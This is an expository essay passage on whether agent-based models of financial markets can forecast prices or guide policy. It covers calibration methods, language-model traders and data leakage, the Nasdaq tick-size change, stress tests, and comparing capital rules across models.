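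One possible reason for GDP's smaller errors is that errors in its components can cancel out. GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government consumption and exports, minus imports. Austria's exports are worth about 52% of GDP and its imports about 48%. If a forecaster overestimates both by 5%, the export error adds 2.6% to the GDP forecast and the import error subtracts 2.4%, leaving an error of 0.2%.

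In another test, which partly supports this explanation, Poledna and colleagues gave the autoregression and the agent-based model the actual later values of exports, imports and government consumption. At 12 quarters, the autoregression's GDP error fell from 2.9% to 1.4%, and the agent-based model's fell from 3.0% to 1.3%. By contrast, the exchange-rate models that Meese and Rogoff tested forecast worse than a random walk even when given the actual later values of their inputs. But trade and government consumption are part of GDP, so some of the improvement in the GDP forecasts is arithmetic. A real forecaster would also have to predict them.

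GDP also changes slowly, because most people who have a job this quarter will have one next quarter, and companies can't replace their factories overnight. A share price can fall by a tenth in a day even if the company's staff and equipment haven't changed. And when traders act on a correct forecast of a share price, their trades move the price until the forecast is no longer profitable, which they can't do with a forecast of GDP.

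These explanations are plausible, but none of the tests separates them, because GDP differs from share prices in all three ways. House prices could help separate them. They are asset prices, so no accounting identity fixes them, but they move slowly and houses are expensive to trade. If the same agent-based model beat strong benchmarks for house prices but not for share prices, that would suggest that accounting identities are not essential. It would not show whether slow movement or costly trading made the difference.

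## Would better data, calibration or language-model traders make forecasts reliable?

An agent-based forecast can be wrong because the model has the wrong parameters, starts from the wrong state or gives its agents the wrong rules. Even if all of these are right, the forecast can be wrong by chance. Calibration adjusts the parameters, and better data could supply the starting state. Some researchers hope to replace fixed rules with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which might behave more like real traders.

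### Fitting a model without a formula

Statisticians often estimate parameters from the likelihood, which is the probability that a model with given parameters would produce the observed data. The likelihood is easy to calculate for a coin. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the probability of a particular sequence of seven heads and three tails is 0.6⁷ × 0.4³, or about 0.18%. Trying other values shows that the sequence is most likely at 70%.

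For most agent-based models, nobody can calculate the likelihood, which is the probability that the model would produce the observed prices. The data contain prices but not each trader's choices, so the modeller would have to add up the probabilities of every pattern of choices that could have produced those prices. Even 20 traders choosing between two strategies have about a million possible patterns a day, and about 10⁶⁰ over ten days. Dyer, Cannon and colleagues (2022) explain in *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models* that the simulation's code defines the likelihood only implicitly.

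The method of simulated moments compares summary statistics, or moments, instead:

1. The modeller chooses some moments, such as the average size of daily price moves, and computes them from real data.
2. The modeller runs the simulation many times with one set of parameters and averages the same moments.
3. A formula combines the gaps between real and simulated moments into one distance, J.
4. A search program changes the parameters and repeats steps 2 and 3 until J is as small as possible.

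The formula gives less weight to moments that vary a lot by chance. If the moments are uncorrelated, J is the sum of the squared gaps, with each gap first divided by its standard error.

Suppose the average daily move in a real market is 0.80%, with a standard error of 0.02 points, and the correlation between the sizes of moves 100 days apart is 0.10, with a standard error of 0.04. J measures each of the model's errors in standard errors, squares them and adds them up, so a lower J means a better fit. One set of parameters gives 0.84% and 0.12, so J is 2² + 0.5², or 4.25. Another gives 0.81% and zero, so J is 0.5² + 2.5², or 6.5, which is a worse fit. If the modeller had used only the average move, the second set would have fitted better, with a J of 0.25 against 4, even though its volatility has no long memory.

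### Passing a test without forecasting

Zila and Kukacka (2023), in *Moment set selection for the SMM using simple machine learning*, measured how much the choice of moments matters. They generated artificial prices from a seven-parameter version of Franke and Westerhoff's model, then checked how closely different sets of moments recovered those parameters. One search started with 22 moments and repeatedly dropped the one whose removal gave the most accurate estimates. Another started with none and added them one at a time.

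They then fitted the model to S&P 500 returns from January 1980 to September 2022. The p-value in the table is the probability, if the model were correct, of getting a J at least as large as theirs.

| Moments used | Parameter error on artificial data | p-value on S&P 500 data |
|---|---|---|
| Franke and Westerhoff's 9 | 0.568 | 0.042 |
| 15 from another earlier study | 0.501 | below 0.001 |
| 11 left by dropping moments | 0.355 | 0.541 |
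| 18 found by adding moments | 0.363 | below 0.001 |

The best set reduced the parameter error by 38% compared with Franke and Westerhoff's original moments. It was also the only one of the four sets on which the model passed the usual 5% test. Passing doesn't mean the model has a 54% chance of being right. The 18-moment set contains ten of the best set's 11 moments, and the model failed when it had to match the other eight as well. That failure isn't conclusive either, because the test can be unreliable with many correlated moments.

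The passing version also left some parameters very uncertain. Its estimate of how strongly trend followers react had a 95% interval from 0.12 to 3.86, nearly all of the 0 to 4 range the search allowed.

Zila and Kukacka fitted and tested the model on the same S&P 500 returns and did not forecast any later ones. They call the exercise out-of-sample because they had chosen the moments using artificial data. The moments are averages over four decades, so most of them would hardly change if the crash of 1987 had happened in 1997 instead. A model can therefore match them without containing any information about when the next crash will come.

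### Training a network to recognise parameters

Neural posterior estimation gives a range of plausible parameters instead of a single best set. It uses a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples:

1. The modeller draws many sets of parameters from a range that seems reasonable beforehand.
2. The simulation produces one artificial history from each set.
3. The network learns to take a history and assign probabilities to the parameters that might have produced it.
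4. The modeller gives the trained network the real data, and it returns probabilities for the real market's parameters.

During training, the network's penalty for each example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true parameters. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 2.30 if it was 10%. The network therefore does badly if it puts most of the probability on wrong parameters or spreads it too widely.

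Older methods of estimating such probabilities often need hundreds of thousands of simulations, repeated for each new dataset. Dyer and colleagues point out that a trained network can handle new data without further simulations. Wiese and colleagues used this method in their 38-country model of the economy.

The network was trained only on simulated histories, though, and real markets may not resemble any of them. Zhang, Li and Tang (2026), in *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models*, warn that a trained network can become inaccurate when the process behind the data changes. They tried four ways of retraining it with a limited number of new simulations, and none was consistently the most accurate. Retraining helps if the modeller can simulate the new conditions. But if the real market contains a kind of trader that the model leaves out, the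 network will still return probabilities for the parameters of the wrong model.

There is little agreement on the best calibration method. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, 2024) cites one comparison in which methods that estimate probabilities did better on four simple models, and another across 41 models in which no method was clearly best.

### Knowing what traders are doing today

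Even with perfect parameters, a forecaster would not know what each trader holds and believes now. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona distinguish calibration from initialisation, which gives each agent its starting characteristics. They explain that a well-calibrated model might reproduce how often recessions happen, but to match the timing of the 2008 recession it would also need to track hidden imbalances in the financial system.

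Likewise, forecasting the price swing in the earlier example would require knowing both how strongly trend followers react and whether they make up 27% or 60% of the market.

*Amortized neural networks for agent-based model forecasting* (2023) points out that the number of hidden quantities is proportional to the number of agents. Many different sets of holdings can give the same measured totals. For example, if investors have borrowed 100 billion in total, the debt might be spread evenly or concentrated in a few funds that would have to sell if prices fell slightly.

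Data assimilation, long used in weather forecasting, updates the hidden state of a running simulation as new observations arrive. One version, the particle filter, runs many copies of the simulation with different hidden states. Each copy predicts the next observation. When that observation arrives, the filter gives more weight to the copies that came closest, then duplicates successful copies and discards poor ones. *Dealing with uncertainty in agent-based models for short-term predictions* (2019) describes this process as a way to keep a simulation close to the current state of the system.

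In the price-swing example, suppose half the copies assume 27% trend followers and half assume 60%. After the price rises from 100 to 110, they predict 105.4 and 112. The next price turns out to be 111. If unrelated trading typically moves the price by 3 points, the filter should now put 84% of the weight on the 60% share, up from 50%. If it typically moves the price by 10 points, the weight should rise to only 54%. In a noisier market, the filter therefore needs more price observations to estimate the share of trend followers, and that share may change in the meantime.

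Particle filters also require much more computation as agents are added. *An agent-based model of the 2020 international policy diffusion* (2023) describes work on simulated pedestrians in which the number of copies needed grew exponentially with the number of agents. If the number of copies doubled with every ten agents, adding 100 agents would require about 1,000 times as many. A Kalman filter needs less computation because it keeps a running estimate and corrects it after each observation, but it is designed for continuous quantities, such as a share of traders, not categories, such as which strategy one trader is using.

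### Few tests on markets

*Inferring the Composition of a Trader Population in a Financial Market* (2007) uses a Kalman filter to estimate how much weight each simulated trader in an artificial market should have, then predicts the market's next move from the weighted decisions. Particle filters have also helped with calibration. Zila and Kukacka report that a particle filter recovered the parameters of a simple herding model from artificial data with an error of 0.229, compared with 0.285 for their best set of moments. Neither result shows that filtering forecasts real markets better than a random walk. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona consider data assimilation in agent-based models too immature for general guidelines.

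Surveys can measure beliefs more directly. *Estimation of an agent-based model of investor sentiment formation in financial markets* (Lux, 2012) fitted a model of how investors influence one another to weekly surveys of German investors. In a preliminary one-year test with every influence included, the model's squared error for four-week returns was more than five times that of a random walk with drift. After Lux removed the influence of short-term mood on prices, the error was about 7% lower than the random walk's, even though that influence had looked statistically significant in the data used to fit the model. Lux had some reason to remove it, because it had not shown up in a separate statistical model. In the longer German test described at the start, however, no improvement over the random walk was significant.

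Another approach avoids estimating hidden states. In *Rising to the Challenge*, Delli Gatti and Grazzini forecast the economy by finding simulated periods whose totals resemble today's and checking what happened next. If 1,000 simulated periods resemble the present and a recession follows 80 of them, the forecast probability of a recession is 8%. They report accurate forecasts of investment and the output gap (the difference between actual and normal output) one period ahead. This method takes much less computation than tracking every agent, but it gives the same forecast for any two economies with the same totals, even if one has much riskier debts.

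### Turning a prompt into an order

Better data on traders' holdings would not help much if the model were wrong about how traders respond to events. Researchers who simulate traders with language models use written instructions instead of equations. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market with 32 traders and five US shares. Each trader starts as either a fundamentalist or a technical trader, who relies on past prices and volumes. Its prompt may also describe up to four traits, such as a tendency to follow the majority.

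Every trading day, a program sends the language model the latest share data and the trader's cash, holdings and past results. The program keeps the trader's personality in a memory file so that it carries over from day to day. The model chooses whether to buy, sell or hold each share. The program carries out the orders at the next opening price and records the results. It also keeps a shadow account showing what the trader would have earned with the other style. Every ten trading days, the model receives both results and the proportion of traders using each style, and chooses whether to switch styles.

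Li and colleagues ran this market through 2024 with four language models. The prices were historical, so the simulated traders' orders could not change them. The experiment therefore tests the traders' behaviour without the feedback that agent-based models are meant to capture.

The table compares traders whose prompts included a trait with traders whose prompts did not. It gives the probability that a trader from the first group would score higher on a measure of that trait than one from the second, with ties counted as half. If including the trait made no difference, the probability would be 50%.

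| Trait in the prompt | GPT-4o mini | Gemini | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its style after losses | 84% | 79% | 76% | 79% |
| Follows the majority | 55% | 54% | 55% | 68% |
| Switches to the more profitable style | 68% | 59% | 51% | 51% |
| Turns to fundamentals when prices look wrong | 61% | 48% | 47% | 51% |

The first trait had a clear effect in all four models. Of the other 12 results, only the two at 68% were statistically significant, both with p-values of 0.04, and luck could easily explain them. Even the first trait's effect is ambiguous, because a trader scores points for keeping its style when its returns fall and nothing for switching. A trader that never switched for any reason would get the highest possible score, so the prompt may have made traders reluctant to switch at all.

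Language models can follow simpler instructions. In a 2025 simulation by Alejandro Lopez-Lira in which orders moved prices, they kept to assigned roles such as value investor or market maker. But agent-based forecasting also requires predicting when traders will change their behaviour, and on this point Li and colleagues found little agreement with theory.

### Do they trade like people?

Experiments with human participants are a better benchmark for language models than theory is. In 2025, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Marco Pangallo and Cars Hommes gave language models the price-forecasting task described earlier. The models reproduced the broad difference between positive and negative feedback, but their forecasts varied less across participants than people's did.

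Li and colleagues cite another 2025 study, by Thomas Henning and co-authors, which found that markets of language models often look "too rational". The language-model traders kept prices near fundamental value in a setting where people tend to produce bubbles. A simulation with this flaw would be least useful for predicting bubbles and crashes, the events forecasters care about most. Asking the models to act more emotionally might produce bubbles, but the modeller would then be choosing how much emotion to add, as earlier modellers chose the strength of trend following.

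More lifelike traders also need to improve on very simple ones. In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder showed that simulated traders who bid at random within their budgets could allocate goods almost as efficiently as people. In *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026), Ishbulatov proposes training simulated traders on real people's trading records but has not built them. Reviewing earlier work, Ishbulatov found no direct test of whether psychologically richer traders improve on random ones.

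None of these experiments forecast later market prices and compared the errors with those of a random walk or GARCH. Language models may be more useful for reading news than for simulating traders. Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang found that ChatGPT's ratings of headlines helped predict the next day's share returns, including after its training data ended. The profits shrank as more people adopted language models, as expected when traders compete to use the same public information.

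### When the model has seen the answers

Text from 2024 may describe what happened to share prices that year. A language model trained on that text and asked to "forecast" 2024 can recall the outcome instead of predicting it, a problem called leakage. Suppose a model has no forecasting skill but has memorized the market's direction on 20% of days. If it guesses at random on the rest, it will be right about 60% of the time, which would be an extraordinary record for a real forecaster.

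Lopez-Lira, Tang and Mingyin Zhu showed in 2025 that language models could recall exact past values of some economic and financial series. Telling the models to ignore anything after a certain date did not prevent this recall. Removing company names did not reliably prevent it either, because the models could often identify the company a passage described.

Li and colleagues simulated a year that could be a fair test for one of their models but not for another, because the models' training data ended at different times. OpenAI gives October 2023 as the cutoff for GPT-4o mini, and Google gives January 2025 for the Gemini model they used. Leakage of that year's results into the training data matters less for a study of trading styles than it would for a forecast, but a model that had learned which shares did well could have earned more and had less reason to switch styles.

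Language models have probably also been trained on papers about laboratory experiments on bubbles with human traders, so they might reproduce a famous result because the setup resembles one in those papers. Researchers can reduce this risk by changing the prices, the wording and the rules.

The safest forecasting test uses only events from after a model's training ended, but this takes time. A model that correctly predicts the market's direction on 54.5% of days needs about 490 trading days, or nearly two years, before its record is two standard errors better than a coin toss. By then, its developer will probably have replaced it. Researchers can instead train a model only on text from before the test period, but this is expensive for a powerful model.

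### If many traders use the same model

Language models may also change the markets researchers want to simulate. If many investors rely on similar models, their mistakes may cancel out less. Suppose 100 traders each misjudge a share's value by a typical 1%. Their average judgement is typically off by 0.1% if their errors are independent, but by about 0.7% if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5.

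In the experiments, language models differed less from one another than people did, which gives some reason to expect language-model traders to behave alike. But traders that behave alike do not necessarily copy one another. In 2025, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists in the Federal Reserve System, repeated a classic herding experiment with language models. The models relied more on their own information than people had, which could make some bubbles less likely.

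Trading programs can also learn to behave alike without sharing a language model. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated programs that learned by trial and error. The programs came to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have under competition, although they could not communicate and nobody had programmed them to cooperate. Prices then reflected less of the information the programs had.

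All of this evidence comes from laboratories and simulations. The closest real example is from August 2007, when hedge funds with similar computer-driven strategies suffered heavy losses within a few days. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo suggested that one or more large funds had sold in a hurry, which lowered the value of the others' holdings. A widely used language model might cause something similar if an update or a misread news story led many investors to sell at once, but nobody has shown that this has happened.

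If many traders used similar language models, some of their trades could become easier to predict. Anyone with access to a popular model could ask it what it would buy tomorrow and buy first. This would work at least until enough other people did the same.

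## Can a model that forecasts poorly still guide decisions?

Some modellers reply that forecasting was never the main purpose of their work. In *Why Model?*, Epstein (2008) lists sixteen other reasons to build a model, including explaining events, showing trade-offs and narrowing outcomes to a plausible range. His best-known example is plate tectonics, which explains earthquakes but can't predict when or where the next one will happen. He adds that anyone who imagines how a crisis would unfold is already using a model, usually one with hidden assumptions. Writing the model down lets other people check those assumptions.

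Helbing and Balietti (2010), in *From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design*, prefer to call a model's predictions "model implications", statements of what would happen under given conditions, such as a new regulation. They argue that a regulator could reduce the harm from bubbles without predicting when one will burst, by introducing a mechanism that destroys bubbles while they are small, such as adding randomness to the market. But the claim that this would work is itself a prediction, and a regulator would want evidence for it before acting. Helbing (2011), in *FuturICT*, proposed a "Policy Wind Tunnel" for testing policies in simulation. Engineers trust real wind tunnels because they have compared the results with aircraft in flight many times.

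### Must an explanation predict anything?

Thompson and Derr (2009), in *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict*, reply that plate tectonics is a good explanation because it does predict roughly where earthquakes happen. It can't predict a particular earthquake of a particular strength, but it doesn't fully explain one either. Their disagreement with Epstein is smaller than it sounds, because he accepts that models may predict statistical patterns, such as the distribution of epidemic sizes.

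Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017), in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, distinguish between feeling that an event makes sense and being able to account for what people observe. A story can make sense of a crash afterwards and still predict nothing, so they want researchers to test explanations by their predictions. They accept that even the correct explanation will forecast badly if luck largely determines the outcome, so the fair comparison is with the best forecast anyone could make.

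Hofman and colleagues show how easily a predictive test can mislead. Using one Twitter dataset and one model, they found that one researcher could reasonably call the predictions "extremely accurate" while another could conclude that 60% of the variation remained unexplained, depending only on which posts they included and how they measured success. They therefore recommend that researchers who claim to confirm a hypothesis register their methods and predictions in advance.

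A market model can guide decisions without forecasting tomorrow's price. If it is meant to guide policy, the obvious test is whether it correctly predicts the effects of a policy change. *Different modelling purposes* (2019) warns that confusing one purpose with another can fatally weaken a project while making it seem better than it is. For example, a simulation that illustrates well how herding could cause a crash isn't necessarily a sound basis for setting banks' capital requirements.

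### From sixteenths to pennies

Few market simulations have faced a policy test. *Adaptive Agents and Data Quality in Agent-Based Financial Markets* (2023) says that such models have largely remained "an academic novelty". One exception is a simulation the consultancy BiosGroup built for the Nasdaq stock market in the late 1990s. Nasdaq's tick size, the step in which share prices move, was then a sixteenth of a dollar, or 6.25 cents. Nasdaq reduced it to one cent in March and April 2001.

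The main question was how the bid-ask spread would change. The spread is the gap between the lowest price at which an investor can buy and the highest price at which they can sell. It is a cost to investors and normally can't be smaller than one tick.

In *An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market*, Outkin (2012) describes a simulation he helped to build. Investors trade a single stock with market makers, using imprecise information about its true value. Some traders follow a "parasitic" strategy, beating the best quote by one tick, the smallest allowed price change, so that they trade first. Getting ahead of someone who wants to buy 1,000 shares costs $62.50 with the old tick of 6.25 cents, but only $10 with the new tick of one cent. The modellers used confidential records that showed which market maker had made each trade.

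They made six main predictions before the change:

| Prediction | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Prices will reflect true value less well | Indirect, because nobody can observe true value |
| Volume will rise, perhaps by 15% to 600% | It rose by about 1% at first |
| Investors may not gain on average | Trading costs fell for small and large investors |
| Market makers' strategies will change abruptly | Outkin reports clear support |
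| Spreads may cluster more at certain sizes | A Nasdaq study found clustered quotes |
| Parasitic strategies may work better | Traders stepped ahead of large orders more often |

*Nasdaq Modeling and Complex Systems Prediction* (Outkin, 2019) counts five of the six as correct. The incorrect one was probably volume. *NASDAQ Reports Smooth Sailing with Decimal Switch*, an article on the pensions news site PLANSPONSOR, gives Nasdaq's own early figures, which show that the number of trades rose by about 5% and volume by 1%.

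The prediction about parasitic strategies did best. *Securities Markets* (2005), a report to Congress by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that large investors had become less willing to display their orders because other traders could now step ahead of them for a penny. The prediction about investors' gains deserves less credit. GAO found that large investors' trading costs had fallen by 30% to 53%, but it thought falling share prices and other changes might have contributed. Several of the predictions are also hard to refute because they say only that something "may" happen.

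Outkin's list does not include the spread. According to *Agent-Based Modeling* (Bonabeau, 2002), the simulation suggested that a smaller tick could widen the spread. But Nasdaq reported that the average spread fell from 7.8 to 3.8 cents, and GAO found a 68% fall when it compared 2000 with the years up to 2004. A much simpler argument would have given the right direction. The average spread had been barely above the old minimum of 6.25 cents, so many spreads were probably at the minimum and likely to fall once Nasdaq lowered it.

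### A forecast that had passed an earlier test

In *Tick size and spreads*, Loistl, Schossmann and Veverka (2004) built a different simulation of the same change. They first applied it to 1997, when Nasdaq cut the tick from an eighth of a dollar to a sixteenth. They calculated that spreads on shares priced above $10 should have fallen by 13.7%, and two studies of actual prices had found falls of 10.9% and 14.7%. The researchers took this agreement as strong evidence that their method was reliable. For the 2001 change, they forecast an average fall of 7.9%, but Nasdaq reported a fall of 51%.

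Much of the error came from fitting straight lines to the simulation results. The researchers simulated four shares at seven tick sizes, from 50 cents down to one cent, and fitted a line to each share's average spreads. The change from 6.25 cents to one cent covers only about a tenth of that range, so the line allows for only a small fall in the spread. For Juniper Networks in a falling market, the simulated spread dropped from 32.6 cents to 3.0 cents, but the line gives a fall of 7%.

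Without the lines, the simulated spreads fall by an average of 15% for the 1997 change and 52% for the 2001 change, both close to what happened. The match may be partly luck, because the 2001 results for individual shares range from a 92% fall to a 36% rise. All the rises were for Cisco, one of Nasdaq's most heavily traded shares, whereas GAO found that spreads on heavily traded Nasdaq shares fell by 79%.

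A model that makes different predictions for different shares is easier to test. In *Tick Size, Trading Strategies and Market Quality*, Werner, Rindi and colleagues (2022) used a theoretical model to predict that a smaller tick would narrow spreads for shares that are easy to trade but make the market worse for those that are not. They found support for this in tick changes in Japan and the United States.

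Regulators can also run a trial. From 2016 to 2018, the US authorities raised the tick from one cent to five for some smaller companies and kept it at one cent for others as a comparison. *Subsidizing Liquidity with Wider Ticks* reports that market makers' daily profits rose by about 40% in shares with the wider tick. The companies that kept the one-cent tick gave researchers an estimate of what would have happened without the policy, which they usually lack when checking a conditional forecast.

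### Mortgage limits and a rehearsed crisis

Regulators can't easily experiment on a national housing market. In a 2016 Bank of England paper, Rafa Baptista and colleagues simulated UK renters, first-time buyers, home owners and landlords. In the simulation, having more landlords made booms and busts in house prices larger, while limiting the share of mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income made them smaller.

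The Bank had already introduced a limit of this kind in 2014, so the paper did not forecast its effects. House price growth slowed between 2016 and 2019, then picked up during the pandemic. But taxes on landlords also rose in 2016, so we can't tell from house prices since then how much the limit helped.

In its system-wide exploratory scenario, completed in 2024, the Bank of England surveyed real companies instead of simulating them. About 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other companies described how they would respond to ten days of severe market stress. The Bank worked out the combined effects of their responses and then asked them to respond again.

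Some funds expected to borrow more from banks, using bonds as security, than the banks were willing to lend. This finding is useful even if nobody can forecast the next crisis. If funds plan to borrow 10 billion and banks plan to lend them 6 billion, the funds can't all carry out their plans.

The Bank also concluded that the UK government bond market would keep working in the scenario, but corporate bonds could suddenly become very hard to sell. These conclusions are less secure because they depend on companies acting in a panic as they told their regulator they would.

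### Why errors can go unseen

Even a conditional forecast depends on how people would respond. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 8, and a regulator raises the minimum capital ratio from 8% to 10%. If the bank sells new shares worth 2 and uses the money to repay debt, it can keep lending as much as before. If it can't or won't sell shares, it must shrink its assets to 80. A model that wrongly assumes the bank will sell shares could therefore miss a 20% cut in lending.

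Past data may not show how people will respond to a new policy because, as Lucas argued, the policy can change the behaviour that the data describe. Outkin's 2019 slides list several ways traders could invalidate a forecast of a rule change's effects. They might leave the market, move to another trading venue, discover a strategy the modeller had not considered, or lobby the regulator.

The event imagined in a stress test may also never happen. If it has a 5% chance each year, the chance that it occurs within ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Over the same ten years, analysts could check weekly share-price forecasts against actual prices about 520 times.

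Even when a crisis comes, it may not match the scenario. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed a European stress test in July 2011, and governments had to rescue it that October. The test's scenario had not included a Greek default, and Dexia held a lot of Greek debt. Dexia's failure did not refute the conditional forecast, but the pass badly misled anyone who took it as a sign of safety. The backtest on US bank failures had a similar weakness, because the fire-sale model worked well only when researchers chose the right loans to shock.

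### Choosing between two capital rules

A regulator who doesn't trust any single model can compare policies across several. Suppose the choice is between minimum capital ratios of 8% and 10%. The stricter rule makes crises less likely but reduces lending, which costs 0.4% of GDP a year, compared with 0.1% under the 8% rule. A crisis costs 40% of a year's GDP. The expected annual cost of each rule, as a percentage of GDP, is then

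cost of reduced lending + 40 × annual probability of a crisis

The regulator has three models. In its favourite, losses spread only through unpaid debts. The others add mild or severe fire sales.

| Model | Crisis probability, 8% rule | Crisis probability, 10% rule | Cost of 8% rule | Cost of 10% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid debts only | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Mild fire sales | 2.5% | 1.0% | 1.1 | 0.8 |
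| Severe fire sales | 5.0% | 1.5% | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The 8% rule has the lowest expected cost in the favourite model. But if the regulator won't accept an expected cost above 1% of GDP a year, only the 10% rule is acceptable in all three models. Choosing the 10% rule costs an extra 0.1% of GDP if the favourite model is right, while choosing the 8% rule costs an extra 1.1% if fire sales are severe.

The regulator could also weight the models by how likely each is to be right. If it considers the two fire-sale models equally likely, the 8% rule has the lower expected cost only when the regulator is more than 87.5% sure of its favourite model.

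This method still requires judgement about which models to include. If someone added an extreme model in which only a 30% ratio prevents disaster, a regulator who looked only at the worst case would have to choose 30%. Predictive tests help to show which models belong in the table, so they matter even for a regulator who never publishes a forecast.

### When a ranking survives bad forecasts

The three models give probabilities of a crisis under the 8% rule ranging from 1% to 5% a year. The regulator can choose a rule without knowing which estimate is right. The 10% rule costs an extra 0.3% of GDP in lost lending, so it is better whenever it reduces the annual probability of a crisis by more than 0.3/40, or 0.75 percentage points. It does so in both fire-sale models.

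Errors that affect both rules equally don't change the ranking. Suppose all three models leave out a danger, such as a war, that adds 2 percentage points to the probability of a crisis under either rule. Every cost in the table is then too low by 0.8, and the forecasts are badly wrong, but the gap between the rules doesn't change.

An error can change the ranking if it affects one rule more than the other. Suppose the 10% rule pushes some lending into unregulated funds, which adds 1 percentage point to the probability of a crisis under that rule only. With mild fire sales, the cost of the 10% rule rises from 0.8 to 1.2, so the 8% rule becomes the better choice at 1.1. If all three models leave out these funds, none of them includes this effect, and their agreement doesn't show that the ranking is right.

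Small modelling choices can have the same effect. When Ratliff-Crain and colleagues rebuilt a market model, a different reading of one trading rule reversed a result. Before relying on a ranking, a regulator should look for assumptions that favour one policy over the other and check how far each would have to change to reverse the ranking.
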